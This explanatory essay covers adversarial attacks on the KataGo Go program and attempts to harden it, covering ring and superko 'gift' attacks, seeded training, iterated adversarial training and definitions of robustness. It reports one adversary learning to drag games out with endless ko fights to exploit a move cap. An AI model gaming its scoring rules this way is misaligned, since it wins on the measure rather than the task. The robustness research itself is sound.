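The original adversary won only 2.5% of its games against Tseng and colleagues' transformer at 512 visits. From that result alone, the transformer would have seemed almost immune, but after retraining, the adversary won 78% against the same network with 128 times as much search. The 2.5% comes from games that started from an empty board, so it isn't directly comparable with the hybrid's 23.91%.

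The hybrid results suggest that connecting distant parts of the board helps. The same hybrid was also better at reading ladders, long zigzag chases that can cross the whole board. It predicted 80.01% of them correctly, compared with 59.15% for the convolutional network. So a better architecture may make the right rule easier to learn, even though changing it didn't solve the problem for Tseng and colleagues.

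In 2026 the KataGo project released its own networks based on transformers, and AI Sensei, a website that analyses people's Go games, switched its servers to the strongest of them. The site reports significantly stronger analysis at almost the same speed, with fewer mistakes in complicated fights.

No one seems to have published a test of these new networks on ring positions, with either the old adversaries or a retrained one. KataGo's training games have included ring positions since December 2022, so if the new networks handled rings well, the reason could be those positions rather than the transformer.

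### Too few layers, or too little search

The transformer's difficulty with large rings probably isn't mainly due to 16 layers being too few to work out their status. Tseng and colleagues considered this explanation and looked at smaller boards, where everything is closer together and limited depth should matter noticeably less. The transformer was still highly vulnerable on 13×13 boards, much as the original KataGo network had been on 12×12.

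The researchers also built a position by hand on an 11×11 board in which Black was winning because White's ring was doomed. At 512 visits, the transformer gave White a 79.9% chance of winning, averaged over ten trials. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, its estimate for White fell to 1.7%. The board was small and the rest of the position had hardly changed, so a lack of layers is not a very convincing explanation for the error. They don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

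More search corrected this particular mistake. At 2,048 visits the transformer gave White only a 6.5% chance of winning in the ring position, presumably because the search had read far enough ahead to find the danger. On a full-sized board the capture can be many more moves away, and KataGo still lost most of its games to the original attack even with ten million visits per move.

KataGo's search can miss the capture of a ring when the capture is many moves away. Suppose the adversary needs eight more moves to capture the ring, and the search gives each of these moves a tenth of the visits that reach that point. Even if KataGo's replies never interfere, only one visit in 10<sup>8</sup> reaches the capture, so a search with ten million visits would probably miss it. A real search doesn't divide its visits so evenly, but it is unlikely to put more into this line while the network evaluates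 the ring as safe.

According to Tseng and colleagues, the decisive mistake in a cyclic attack can come almost any number of moves before the actual loss. *Vision transformer* describes a game in which the transformer, using 65,536 visits, had no way to save its ring after move 283, but the adversary didn't capture it until move 335.

Attackers can exploit this. When Pelrine beat the transformer, he made sure his own stones around the ring had plenty of liberties. The transformer then couldn't save its ring at the last minute by capturing some of them, so it had to detect the danger early. The error comes from the network, and limited search explains why KataGo fails to catch it in time.

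### Too few dying rings in the training games

After convolution was ruled out as the cause, Tseng and colleagues named self-play as a likely candidate. A program that only plays a copy of itself may develop habits that nothing in its training games corrects.

Suppose KataGo builds a vulnerable ring while playing against itself. Its opponent, being a copy, also rates the ring as safe and doesn't attack it. The ring survives, and the network trains on a result that appears to confirm the ring was safe. KataGo's training includes some random variation, but a few random moves are unlikely to capture a large ring, because that takes a long series of deliberate ones.

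This account is plausible, but self-play can't be the whole explanation. To save computing power, Ju and colleagues trained both of their full-sized networks on a million games between strong human players, with no self-play. The convolutional network still lost to the original adversary in 70.44% of the games that started from a ring. This is only one fairly small network, but it shows that a Go program can have this problem without self-play.

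Neither human games nor self-play provides many examples of large rings being captured. According to lightvector, such rings are so rare in professional games that it is hard to find enough natural examples to train on. When one does appear in a game between strong humans, its owner usually notices the danger and saves it. In self-play, the ring survives because the opponent doesn't attack it.

This fits well with Wu's idea about counting. The shortcut explains why networks overrate rings, and the lack of dying rings explains why training doesn't correct them. It also explains why such different designs, trained by different teams, share the same weakness.

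People seem to need far fewer examples, since a short explanation is enough even for a novice. A network has to learn the right rule from the results of its training games, and a rule that is right more than 99.9% of the time gives it very few mistakes to learn from.

The adversary could make up for the shortage by producing as many positions with endangered ring-shaped groups as needed. Wu wrote that an early experiment was already testing whether adding a tiny percentage of these positions to KataGo's training would force the network to learn the correct rule.

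## What it means for a hardened evaluator to be robust

The simplest way to find out whether ring positions in KataGo's training had helped was to let the original adversary play the newly trained network. If the adversary lost every game, it would be natural to call the network robust. But people use that word for at least four claims, each stronger than the one before, and such a result would support only the weakest:

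- The hardened program beats the recorded attack, meaning the adversary exactly as it was before the hardening.
- It still wins after someone retrains that adversary against it.
- It resists the whole attack family. For KataGo, that means every way of getting it to form a large ring and overlook the danger.
- It resists attacks of any family, including ones nobody has thought of.

A fixed attack stays the same after the program is hardened, while an adaptive attack is trained or retrained against the hardened program. Fixed attacks are easy to test because they only require playing some games, but an adaptive attack takes a new training run. A single reliable attack can refute the claim that a program resists a whole family of attacks, or every family, but no experiment can confirm either claim because both cover attacks that don't exist yet.

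A patch is a change that stops the known attacks but leaves other attacks on the same error easy to find. A patched program passes every test against the old adversary, so its developer could easily think the error was gone.

A change can also remove one error completely and still leave the program easy to beat. The rule that Wang and colleagues added to stop KataGo from passing too early is probably an example. It prevented early passes, so it wasn't a patch in this sense, but KataGo still lost to the ring attack with the rule in place.

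### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers who defend image classifiers had already encountered the difference between fixed and adaptive attacks. In a standard version of their problem, the attacker tries to make the classifier choose the wrong label by changing each pixel value by at most 8/255 of its range. Many early defences did well against existing attacks but failed against attacks designed to beat them.

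*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) defines an adaptive attack as one that the attacker constructs after the defence is completely specified, using knowledge of how it works. If the developer then changes the defence, tests against the old version no longer count, and the attacker has to take the new version into account.

By 2020, adaptive tests had become the norm, but many were too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, even though their developers had tried to test them adaptively. This shows that a developer's failure to break their own defence is weak evidence of its robustness. It doesn't show that every defence of the time was broken, because Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen as teaching examples.

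Progress since then has been slow. The main leaderboard, *RobustBench*, tests each classifier with the same ensemble of attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares RobustBench entries with ordinary classifiers. The most robust entry on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, gets 93.6% of unaltered images right and 75.28% under attack. On ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes, the figures are 78.8% and 62.12%. The best ordinary classifiers get 99.5% of unaltered images right on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet. The newest RobustBench entry dates from 2024. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes even this simplified problem as largely unsolved after a decade.

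The leaderboard's attacks search for new alterations against each classifier, which is a harder test than replaying old altered images. But they use the same search methods against every defence. The classifiers' true accuracy under attack could therefore be lower than the leaderboard shows, and its organisers invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. Designing one used to take an expert. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reported that AI agents broke 37% of a set of real defences on their own, and today's models are much stronger.

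Those scores also cover only one kind of alteration at a time. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) examined whether robustness carries over to other kinds. They trained classifiers against small pixel changes and tested them on six other attacks, including artificial fog and snow. A score of 100 on their scale means that a classifier does roughly as well as one trained against that attack.

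| Training against pixel changes | Score against pixel changes | Average score against the six other attacks |
|---|---|---|
| none | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| limit of 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| limit of 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| limit of 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

So training against one attack helped somewhat against the others, but past a certain point, training against larger changes made the classifiers worse against unfamiliar attacks. A developer who looked only at the middle column would have preferred the limit of 16 to the limit of 8. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a later benchmark tested 16 models on nine types of attack at 20 strengths and found that their worst-case performance was below random guessing.

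### Human robustness

The limit on pixel changes gives image researchers a clear definition of failure, because a tiny change shouldn't alter the label. Go has no equivalent, since an opponent may play any legal move and can fairly win by being better. Tseng and colleagues therefore propose three definitions of robustness for Go programs, which they think could also apply to other AI systems.

A program is human-robust if it doesn't fail where a person would succeed. The test uses a hypothetical observer who knows everything about the program and its opponent, and who can ask a person to make some of the program's decisions. The program passes if the observer can never find a point where a person of ordinary skill would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better result. In Go, "substantially better" naturally means winning instead of losing.

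The observer picks the moment because the person would otherwise have to predict the program's mistakes or outplay it for the whole game. But the person doesn't get the benefit of hindsight. The word "intentionally" excludes good moves made for bad reasons. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which wastes moves but may remove stones that an adversary was planning to use. Those beginners would lose this protection as they got better at Go.

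The original KataGo clearly fails this test. An amateur who took over KataGo's side while the ring could still be saved would capture the stones inside it. Losing to a stronger program wouldn't count as a failure, because the amateur would lose too.

The definition also has to specify which opponents count. Tseng and colleagues consider those that an attacker could train with a reasonable amount of computing power. Without some restriction, no program could qualify as robust, because one could always imagine an unbeatable opponent that resigns whenever it plays a human.

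Image classifiers probably aren't human-robust either. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) points out that attackers can often reduce a classifier with superhuman accuracy to random guessing, which is far worse than even the most uninformed person would do. People also seem vulnerable to some altered images, though, when they have little time to look.

### Training-compute robustness

Human robustness takes no account of what an attack costs within the chosen set of opponents. Tseng and colleagues' second definition measures that cost directly. Training-compute robustness at level *p* is the least computing power that can train an adversary to win at least a fraction 1 − *p* of its games against the victim:

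$$R_p(v) = \min_{a}\ \{\,\text{cost}(a) : \Pr(a \text{ beats } v) \ge 1-p\,\}$$

Here *v* is the victim with a fixed amount of computation per move, and *a* ranges over every adversary that the allowed training methods could produce and that uses no more computation per move than the victim. The adversary has to win half its games at the 50% level and 90% of them at the 10% level.

The limit on computation per move prevents an attacker from winning just by searching more. Because it limits computation rather than visits, an adversary with 600 visits can qualify against a victim with 512. About half of the adversary's visits run only its own small network, so its whole search takes little more computation than 300 of the victim's visits. The pass adversary's wins against KataGo without search wouldn't qualify, because KataGo used only one visit.

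Experiments can only give an upper bound on this measure, because someone might find an attack that takes less compute. If an adversary that took 2,223 GPU-days to train wins 90% of its games, then the victim's robustness at the 10% level is at most 2,223 GPU-days. For the original ring attack, an earlier version of the adversary already lowers the bound to about 1,206 GPU-days.

A lower bound on the compute needed to beat a program would require ruling out every training method that uses less compute, and nobody can try them all. Even a run that seems stuck may suddenly improve. The original ring adversary made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it abruptly found a strategy that worked against KataGo at high visits. If researchers had stopped the run early, KataGo would have looked more robust than it was.

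Relative training-compute robustness is the compute needed for the attack divided by the compute used to train the victim. At the 50% level, this ratio can't exceed 1, because an attacker could always repeat the victim's training with the same compute and get an equally strong player. Using the same amount of search as the victim, that player would win half its games. If the attacker can copy the victim's weights, the attack needs no training compute. At stricter levels the ratio can exceed 1, because an equally strong player doesn't win 90% of the time.

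This ceiling matters when an attack uses a lot of compute. The adversary that beat the transformer took more than four times as much compute in total as the transformer itself. That doesn't mean the transformer's relative robustness at the 50% level was above four, because the attacker could have reached that level by training a second transformer. A ratio far below 1 is more informative, because it means the attacker found a method that takes much less compute than building an equally good Go program.

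### Inference-compute robustness

The third definition concerns whether a program can correct its mistakes by searching longer. Inference-compute robustness against a particular adversary is how quickly the victim's win rate rises as it searches more. For a set of adversaries, Tseng and colleagues take the slowest rise. As a baseline, they let the victim play a copy of itself with a fixed amount of search. If extra search helps much less against the adversary than against the copy, the victim isn't robust in this sense.

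More search helped KataGo much more against one of the two original attacks than the other. It needed only 32 visits to stop losing to the pass adversary. Against the ring adversary, going from 4,096 visits to ten million, about 2,400 times as many, raised KataGo's win rate only from 2.7% to 28%.

Tseng and colleagues' strength estimates indicate the usual benefit of that much search. They imply an Elo rating of about 2,740 for the same KataGo network with one visit and about 5,120 with 4,096. Under the standard Elo formula, a 2,380-point difference makes the stronger side almost a million-to-one favourite. The comparison is rough, because extra search usually helps less when a program already searches deeply, but diminishing returns probably don't explain all of such a large gap.

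A program can do well on this measure and badly on the others. KataGo could avoid losing to the pass attack by searching, but a person wouldn't have needed to search to avoid it.

### Total and marginal cost

When an attacker builds on earlier work, the cost of an attack depends on whether that work counts. One KataGo network from May 2024, which had trained on ring positions, took about 41,511 GPU-days to train in total. An adversary that beat it cost 3,671 GPU-days in total, so its relative cost was

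$$\frac{3{,}671}{41{,}511} \approx 8.8\%$$

But the adversary began as a copy of an earlier ring attack, which accounted for 3,378 of those GPU-days. Only the remaining 293 were new:

$$\frac{293}{41{,}511} \approx 0.7\%$$

An attacker who started with nothing and followed the same route would need roughly the total compute, 8.8%. An attacker who already has the earlier attack would need the marginal compute, 0.7%. Both figures are upper bounds, and they differ by a factor of more than twelve.

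The extra effort an attacker needs beyond the known attack is usually a better guide than the total effort to whether a defence is a patch, because the known attack already exists by the time anyone defends against it. Total effort matters more for a new program that nobody has attacked yet.

Neither percentage compares the attack's compute with that of the hardening alone, because most of the 41,511 GPU-days went into ordinary Go training. The last KataGo network before the hardening began had already taken about 23,099 GPU-days. Dividing the 293 new GPU-days by all the compute used since then gives 1.6%, but most of that compute also went into ordinary self-play. If one could isolate the compute used for hardening, the attack's compute would be a larger percentage of it.

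### How new an adversary is

If an adversary needs little additional training to beat a hardened program, the defence may be weak, or the adversary may just have started very close to a working attack. It therefore helps to know where the adversary's training began.

An adversary that starts from random weights is the newest kind, because it has no earlier strategy to reuse. Wang and colleagues trained their original ring adversary this way. An adversary that starts from an early checkpoint, a version saved partway through training, has some help. Tseng and colleagues used a checkpoint from 164 GPU-days into the ring adversary's training, when it could beat KataGo without search but wasn't yet using rings. An adversary that starts from a finished attack is the least new, because it can already build and capture rings.

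If a finished attack works again after a little retraining, the hardened program can't handle close variations of what it trained on. If an adversary starting from the early checkpoint learns to use rings for the first time, that is better evidence that rings are still among the easiest weaknesses to find. It may also find a different weakness, which is why Tseng and colleagues used the early checkpoint when they wanted more varied attacks. None of their adversaries started from random weights, so their experiments don't measure how much training an adversary would need to beat a hardened KataGo from scratch.

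An attack can also fail because of the network it starts from. When Tseng and colleagues started an adversary from KataGo's own network, its win rate against KataGo stayed flat for 50 million training steps, by which point their other runs had shown clear progress. Being good at Go apparently didn't help it learn to exploit another strong player, at least not quickly.

Access to intermediate versions of the victim also helps an attacker, because the adversary can practise on weaker ones first, as the original ring adversary did. Anyone attacking KataGo's official networks has this advantage, but a company that hardened a program privately could release only the final version. The attacker could still start by limiting how much that version searches, but would not have the earlier versions that show how the defence developed.

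## Training on hand-written positions, and the adversaries that beat it

KataGo's developer, David Wu, publicly released the networks from before and after each change he made to harden the program, so outside researchers could attack them one after another.

Since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's training games have started from positions where a ring attack is already under way, rather than from an empty board. KataGo then plays both sides to the end, as in any other self-play game. The first positions were hand-written and based on the original adversary's strategy. More came later from Go players online, who kept finding other kinds of ring.

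These seeded games provide the endangered rings that ordinary self-play lacks, with the attacking stones already in place. If a ring has only a few liberties left, even a short search can find the capture, and the game's result then trains the value head to evaluate the ring as endangered. Once the value head can detect the danger a few moves ahead, search can use its evaluations to detect it earlier still, so the improvement can probably spread to earlier stages of the attack.

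Tseng and colleagues report that seeded games made up 0.08% of the total at first, or one game in 1,250, and a few tenths of a percent later. Wu had already given the higher figure in early 2023, in a comment on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*.

This defence takes very little compute. It does not require training or running an adversary, and a game that starts halfway through takes no more compute than a full one. KataGo's training used about 2,789 GPU-days between the last network before the hardening and the network of May 2023. If compute is roughly proportional to the number of games, the ring positions, at 0.08% to 0.3% of games, accounted for between two and nine of those GPU-days.

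Wu could have used many more seeded games, but they would have replaced ordinary ones. KataGo's users mostly want a program that plays and analyses normal Go well, and too much practice on strange positions could make it worse at that. Tseng and colleagues used a much larger share of adversarial games in their own hardening experiment, and they say they were more willing than Wu to give up some strength in normal play.

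Wu had some reason to think that seeded games would work. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (2026), an edited podcast conversation, he describes training KataGo on a famous problem from *Igo Hatsuyōron*, a Japanese collection from the early 1700s. In the problem, more than a dozen connected stones are in atari, but capturing them at the wrong moment loses a bigger fight. This situation is so rare in ordinary games that normal KataGo networks misjudge the position badly. Wu trained a copy for a week on games that all started from the problem position, and about halfway through, it began to play interesting moves that he hadn't seen in any earlier analysis.

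But all those games started from the same position. With the ring positions, KataGo had to learn about a huge variety of positions from a few games in every thousand.

### The May 2023 network

After five months of this training, the network rarely lost to the original adversary. *Early adversarial training*, a page on the attack project's website, reports that the adversary lost 1,882 of 2,000 games to the May 2023 network, even when that network played without search. The adversary had won every game against the unhardened network under the same conditions. Tseng and colleagues report that the hardened program never loses to this adversary, presumably when the program uses search.

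Wang and colleagues then trained the original adversary further, this time against the May 2023 network itself. After about 1,155 more GPU-days, the adversary won 188 of 400 games at 4,096 visits, or 47%. At 100,000 visits it won 7 of 40, so its true win rate could be from about 7% to 33%. It still captured rings. The most obvious change was that the ring now formed in the middle of one side of the board instead of in a corner.

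The hardening partly worked. At 4,096 visits, the retrained adversary won only about half as often as the original had against the unhardened network. Retraining the adversary took about half as much compute as finding the original attack, and more than a hundred times as much as the seeded games had probably taken KataGo. By these estimates, defending takes less compute than attacking, but the attacker can train against the finished defence for as long as it needs.

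### A ring attack on the December 2023 network

By December 2023, KataGo had trained on ring positions more than twice as much as the May network had. It had also switched to a new convolutional design that played better with the same computation per move. Tseng and colleagues attacked the strongest network of that month in two ways.

For one attack, the researchers started with the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network and trained it against KataGo's official networks as these came out, from one in August to one on 11 December. They call it the continuous adversary because they kept updating its target. It first trained against a victim with one visit, and spent most of its training against victims with 256 or 512 visits.

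After 1,098 GPU-days of training, the continuous adversary won 65% of its games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536. That network was slightly newer than any the adversary had trained against, so the adversary must have learned something that worked against several versions.

The adversary still captured rings, but it now built nearly the same pattern of stones inside the ring in every game. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the Go program's defensive training had left fewer kinds of ring that worked, so the adversary had to settle on one.

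*Positional adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, describes a game in which KataGo used 65,536 visits. The outline of the ring was visible by about move 65, and the adversary completed its pattern inside the ring at move 122. KataGo could still have saved the ring at move 210 by connecting it to other stones. Even with that much search, it played elsewhere, lost the ring seven moves later, and finished 128.5 points behind.

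### The gift attack

The continuous adversary started with a working ring attack, so it was likely to find another. To encourage a different kind of attack, Tseng and colleagues started a second adversary from the early checkpoint of the original run, which had not yet learned to use rings. They trained it for about 1,700 more GPU-days against the December 2023 network, raising the victim's visits from 4 to 512.

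To save time, the researchers had capped games at 900 moves on a full-sized board, and games that reached the cap counted as wins for whoever was ahead then. Partway through the run, the adversary learned to drag games out with endless ko fights, which could turn a position it would eventually lose into a win. When the researchers began to count unfinished games as losses, the share that reached the cap fell from 59% to 22%. It fell to zero once they penalized an unfinished game more than the heaviest possible defeat.

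The finished adversary won 91% of its games at 512 visits without using rings. It got KataGo to give away two stones in a place where the superko rule prevented it from taking one back.

A simplified version needs only three neighbouring points in a row, A, B and C. KataGo is White and has a stone on B. The other neighbours of A and B are black stones, which belong to a group that will die unless it makes a second eye. The other neighbours of C are white stones.

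| Move | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | empty | White | empty |
| White plays A, the gift | White | White | empty |
| Black plays C and captures both stones | empty | empty | Black |
| White plays B and captures one stone (illegal) | empty | White | empty |

White's move at A leaves its two stones with one liberty, at C. Black plays there and captures both. Black's new stone then has only one liberty, at B, so White would normally capture it at once. But that would recreate the starting position, which positional superko forbids, so White has to play somewhere else. Black then fills B, which turns A into a second eye and brings the dead group to life.

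White had no reason to play at A. Even without superko, the exchange would only have restored the original position. White could have connected at C instead, and the black group would have stayed dead.

As in any ko, White could still recapture after making a threat elsewhere that Black must answer, so the attack works best when KataGo has few such threats.

*Positional adversarial training* describes a full game in which KataGo played White at 512 visits. By move 24, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98%. It first offered two stones at move 206, when the offer was still harmless, and repeated the offer over the following moves. At move 263 the adversary made an eye at the top of the board, and from then on an offer there would save the adversary's whole group.

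KataGo gave away two stones in this way at move 344. The adversary captured them at move 345, superko prevented KataGo from recapturing, and the adversary secured its second eye at move 347. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but at move 366 it made the same mistake on the left side, which decided the game. The adversary won by 10.5 points.

The gift attack counts as a different family because it depends on a different error. KataGo fails to account for a particular rule that will matter two or three moves later, rather than overrating a ring or another large group of its own. In a random sample of ten games from the website, the gift adversary won nine, typically by about 40 points, while the continuous adversary won three in a similar sample, all by more than 110. More search also helps KataGo more against the gift attack than against the ring attacks, probably because the consequences arrive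 so soon.

Tseng and colleagues point out that the mistake is odd, because KataGo trained with superko rules and its network receives a list of the moves that superko forbids. But that list covers only the current position, and the recapture isn't illegal yet when KataGo evaluates the gift. The choice of superko rule almost never affects the best move. The shape also comes up in normal games where the stones were played in a different order and the gift is harmless. Switching the superko rule doesn't change KataGo's estimates in these positions, which suggests that the network never learned that the rule could matter there.

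The gift adversary was less effective against other KataGo networks of the same design, probably because it had learned to steer the December network in particular into the trap. The weakness itself seems to predate the hardening, since Wu found that older networks misjudged the same positions.

### The February 2024 positions and a bigger ring

Tseng and colleagues told Wu about both attacks, and in February 2024 he added positions from them to KataGo's training. Against the May 2024 network, the continuous adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3%. The gift adversary's win rate fell from 91% to zero at 512 visits, measured over 200 games. The continuous adversary's win rate fell faster than the original adversary's had after December 2022, when the decline took several hundred million training steps.

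These are fixed attacks, however. The gift adversary was so closely tuned to the December network that some of its decline might have happened without the new positions. Nobody retrained it against the May 2024 network, so it isn't known whether KataGo now handles the superko trap in general or only the versions Wu took positions from.

For rings, Tseng and colleagues did run the harder test, training an adversary directly against the May 2024 network. They again started from the adversary that had beaten the May 2023 network, not from the newer continuous adversary, and doubled the victim's visits in stages from 16 up to 1,024. After only 293 GPU-days, the adversary won 75% of its games against the network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. Its win rate was still rising, but the researchers stopped training because games against a deeply searching victim took a lot of compute.

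They named this one the big adversary, after the large, oblong rings it gets KataGo to build. In a game on the project's website, KataGo, again playing with 65,536 visits, closed such a ring at move 198 and could no longer save it after that. The adversary captured the ring at move 233. Like Pelrine against the transformer, the adversary had given its surrounding stones plenty of liberties, here by connecting some of them.

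| Network attacked | Adversary | Started from | New GPU-days | Total compute as a share of the victim's | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | retrained original | original ring adversary | 1,155 | 13% | 47% at 4,096 visits; 17.5% at 100,000 |
| December 2023 | continuous | May 2023 adversary | 1,098 | 13% | 65% at 4,096 visits; 27% at 65,536 |
| December 2023 | gift | early checkpoint, before rings | about 1,700 | 6% | 91% at 512 visits |
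| May 2024 | big | May 2023 adversary | 293 | 9% | 75% at 4,096 visits; 56% at 65,536 |

The big adversary also did well against older networks that it had never trained on, so the fourth column doesn't necessarily show that KataGo became easier to attack as the hardening went on. At 65,536 visits, the big adversary won 35% of its games against the December 2023 network. The continuous adversary won 27%, although it had trained for almost four times as long on networks leading up to that one. Tseng and colleagues guess that the continuous adversary was slow because it had to train against so many versions of KataGo and happened to settle on a narrow kind of ring that was hard to improve.

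The same result shows that the big adversary's rings were already a weakness in December 2023. The positions Wu added in February came from another kind of ring, and training on them stopped that kind but not the big adversary's. The February change was a patch in the sense used earlier, because a different attack on the same error took less than 1% of the compute used to train the network.

Hardening may have made the ring attack less reliable. The original adversary won 82% of games against the unhardened KataGo at a million visits, while the big adversary won 56% against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits. But the hardened networks still lacked inference-compute robustness against the strongest ring adversaries, because they needed more search to beat them than to beat a copy of themselves. The gift adversary took less search to beat than the strongest ring adversaries did.

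### What has happened since May 2024

In the conversation with Go Magic, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to misjudge, because it has trained on many more examples. But he also says that nobody knows how to make a neural network handle these positions reliably. Go Magic published the conversation in March 2026, though Wu may have spoken earlier, since the interviewer describes the research on rings as a year or two old.

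According to Wu, there are too many cases to cover. Who wins a race to capture depends on how many liberties each group has, which ones they share, how large their eyes are, whether a ko is involved, and whether two or four groups are fighting. Ten such features with three possibilities each would give 3<sup>10</sup>, or 59,049, combinations, before counting where the groups are and how big the ring is. Examples added by hand can train the network to judge most of these correctly, but it will still get some wrong.

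A network that has learned to count a ring's liberties correctly could still misjudge its eyes. Wu mentions a rule of thumb that an eye in the middle of the board is usually false if the opponent controls at least two of its four diagonal neighbours. That rule fails for the two-headed dragon, the ring that lives with two false eyes.

People seem to have kept collecting examples. In *Go Lives* (2026), Lantz interviewed the Go teacher Nate Morse a month after Shin Jin-seo's match. Morse said that people on a computer Go chat server welcome positions that KataGo truly misreads, because they like to use them for training. He was talking about complicated life-and-death problems in general, though, and didn't mention rings.

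Public records of KataGo's development since then are mostly about strength and speed. The release notes for versions 1.16.0, from April 2025, and 1.16.5, from May 2026, list no changes aimed at ring positions. Wu may still be adding such positions, since new starting positions wouldn't necessarily require a new version of the program.

KataGo's networks have changed a lot. The training log on its website records a larger convolutional design in May 2024. In spring 2026 the project added two strong networks that outside contributors had trained. The first was trained mostly on KataGo's public games, and the second began producing self-play games in April. In late August the project started switching self-play to transformers. According to the log, by mid-September their training was fast and healthy, but training problems were probably keeping them weaker than they should be.

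No one seems to have publicly tested any of these newer networks against a newly trained adversary. Tseng and colleagues chose their May 2024 target because it was the last and strongest network of its design. They did not attack the larger design because they would have had to merge a newer version of KataGo into their attack software to run it. The May 2024 results showed that testing the current networks against old adversaries would be a poor substitute for a new attack.

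## Nine rounds of attack and defence, and the adversaries that beat the result

Wu seeded training with positions from known ring attacks, which stopped those attacks, but then a new ring attack worked. An obvious response is to keep finding new attacks and training against them until there are none left to find. Tseng and colleagues automated this loop, which they call iterated adversarial training, and ran it for nine rounds.

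Besides the repetition, their defence differs from Wu's in two ways. The program plays whole games against the adversary instead of starting from selected positions with a ring already on the board. It needs more games to learn this way, but setting up the training requires no knowledge of Go. Games against the adversary also made up 18% of the total, compared with a few tenths of a percent in KataGo's official training.

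### The procedure

The victims are numbered v1 to v9 and the adversaries a1 to a9. The procedure goes like this:

1. Start with v0, the KataGo network from June 2022, and a0, the original ring adversary that beat it.
2. For the defence in round *n*, take the previous victim and train it further. It plays 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the previous adversary and the other 82% against itself. Stop when its win rate against that adversary levels off. The result is v*n*.
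3. For the attack in round *n*, take the previous adversary and train it further against a frozen copy of v*n*. Stop when it wins most of its games against a victim with a chosen number of visits, or when it has used up its compute. The result is a*n*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until *n* = 9.

The victim v9 trained against a8. The adversary a9 attacks v9, and no victim trained against a9. The starting network dates from before KataGo's training included any ring positions, so v9's resistance to ring attacks comes almost entirely from these nine rounds.

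The self-play games are meant to keep the program good at ordinary Go. In preliminary experiments, the researchers trained copies of the 2022 network on ten mixtures of data. The copies often became much weaker against the original when self-play supplied 80% of the data or less. At 95% or more, they were slower to learn to beat the ring adversary, so the researchers settled on 90%.

That 90% refers to training data, and the 82% refers to games. The victim learns only from its own moves when it plays the adversary, but from both sides' moves when it plays itself, so a self-play game gives the policy head about twice as much data. Out of every 100 games, self-play therefore supplies

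$$\frac{2 \times 82}{2 \times 82 + 18} = \frac{164}{182} \approx 90\%$$

of that data. The researchers also cut the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the network, to a tenth of KataGo's default. At the default rate, the network lost a lot of strength at the start of training.

KataGo trains on a sample from a sliding window of recent games. For the victims, this window was so large, and the defence rounds so short, that the games from every earlier round stayed in it. When v9 trained against a8, its training data still included games against the original adversary. The researchers hadn't planned this, but they think it probably helped each victim keep beating the old adversaries. Without those games, a victim might have forgotten how to handle one kind of ring while learning about another, and the attacker could have gone back to using the first kind.

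The adversaries had a smaller window and much longer training runs, so all the data from one round dropped out during the next.

### How the victims did

Each victim quickly learned to beat the adversary it was training against, winning more than 95% of those games at 256 visits per move. It also beat all the earlier adversaries.

However, the victim's win rate rarely reached 100%, even though the adversary played terrible Go and kept using much the same trick. In the first round, the win rate levelled off after 14 GPU-days, and the researchers trained the victim for another 47 GPU-days but couldn't eliminate the last few losses. The victims also remained vulnerable when they searched very little. At the end of its training, v9 still lost about a quarter of its games to a8 at 8 visits.

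The adversaries improved too. A new adversary that beat its own victim generally beat all the earlier victims as well, even though its training window contained no games from earlier rounds. Each side got better at beating the other's past versions, so they weren't just cycling through the same strategies. The newest attack had the advantage over the newest defence.

The last adversary, a9, won 59% of its games against v9 at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It had never trained against a victim with more than 512 visits. It also won 36% of its games at 4,096 visits against KataGo's official December 2023 network, which came from a different line of training.

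All nine adversaries won by capturing rings, but the rings changed from round to round:

- a1 put a small living group inside the ring and got the victim to build a ring with an eye.
- a2 made the inside group very large.
- a4, a5 and a6 first claimed some territory of their own. They let the victim invade it, and the invading stones cut off a small group and closed the ring around it.
- a7 and a8 built inside groups that contained kos, usually two or three for a7 and one for a8.
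- a9 began with two kos, then dropped them in favour of four stones in a diamond around an empty point. The victim surrounds this diamond with a square.

Training a9 and its predecessors took 7,337 GPU-days, or 26% of the 28,296 used for v9. But the figure for v9 includes the original KataGo network and the original adversary, which already existed. The hardening itself took 4,391 GPU-days, of which 282 went to the nine victims and 4,109 to the adversaries a1 to a8. The final attack took another 1,005. An attacker who already had a8 therefore needed about 23% as much compute to beat the finished defence as it took to build it.

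The hardening also made the program slightly weaker at ordinary Go. At 4,096 visits, v9 has an estimated Elo rating of 5,017, which is 107 points below the network it started from. That gap implies that the older network should win about 65% of games between the two, and it won 66%. Some of the loss may instead come from the researchers' simplifications to KataGo's self-play, such as using only one rule set and leaving out handicap games.

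A loss of 107 points still leaves v9 far stronger than any human in a normal game. In Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* (2024), Wu describes strong Go programs as "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

### What each round cost

Training the nine adversaries took 18 times as much compute as training the nine victims.

| Round | Defence, GPU-days | Attack, GPU-days | Most visits the victim had while the adversary trained |
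|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61 | 238 | 1,024 |
| 2 | 16 | 439 | 1,024 |
| 3 | 10 | 273 | 256 |
| 4 | 8 | 1,195 | 256 |
| 5 | 12 | 862 | 32 |
| 6 | 38 | 304 | 16 |
| 7 | 20 | 491 | 64 |
| 8 | 32 | 308 | 16 |
| 9 | 85 | 1,005 | 512 |
| Total | 282 | 5,114 | |

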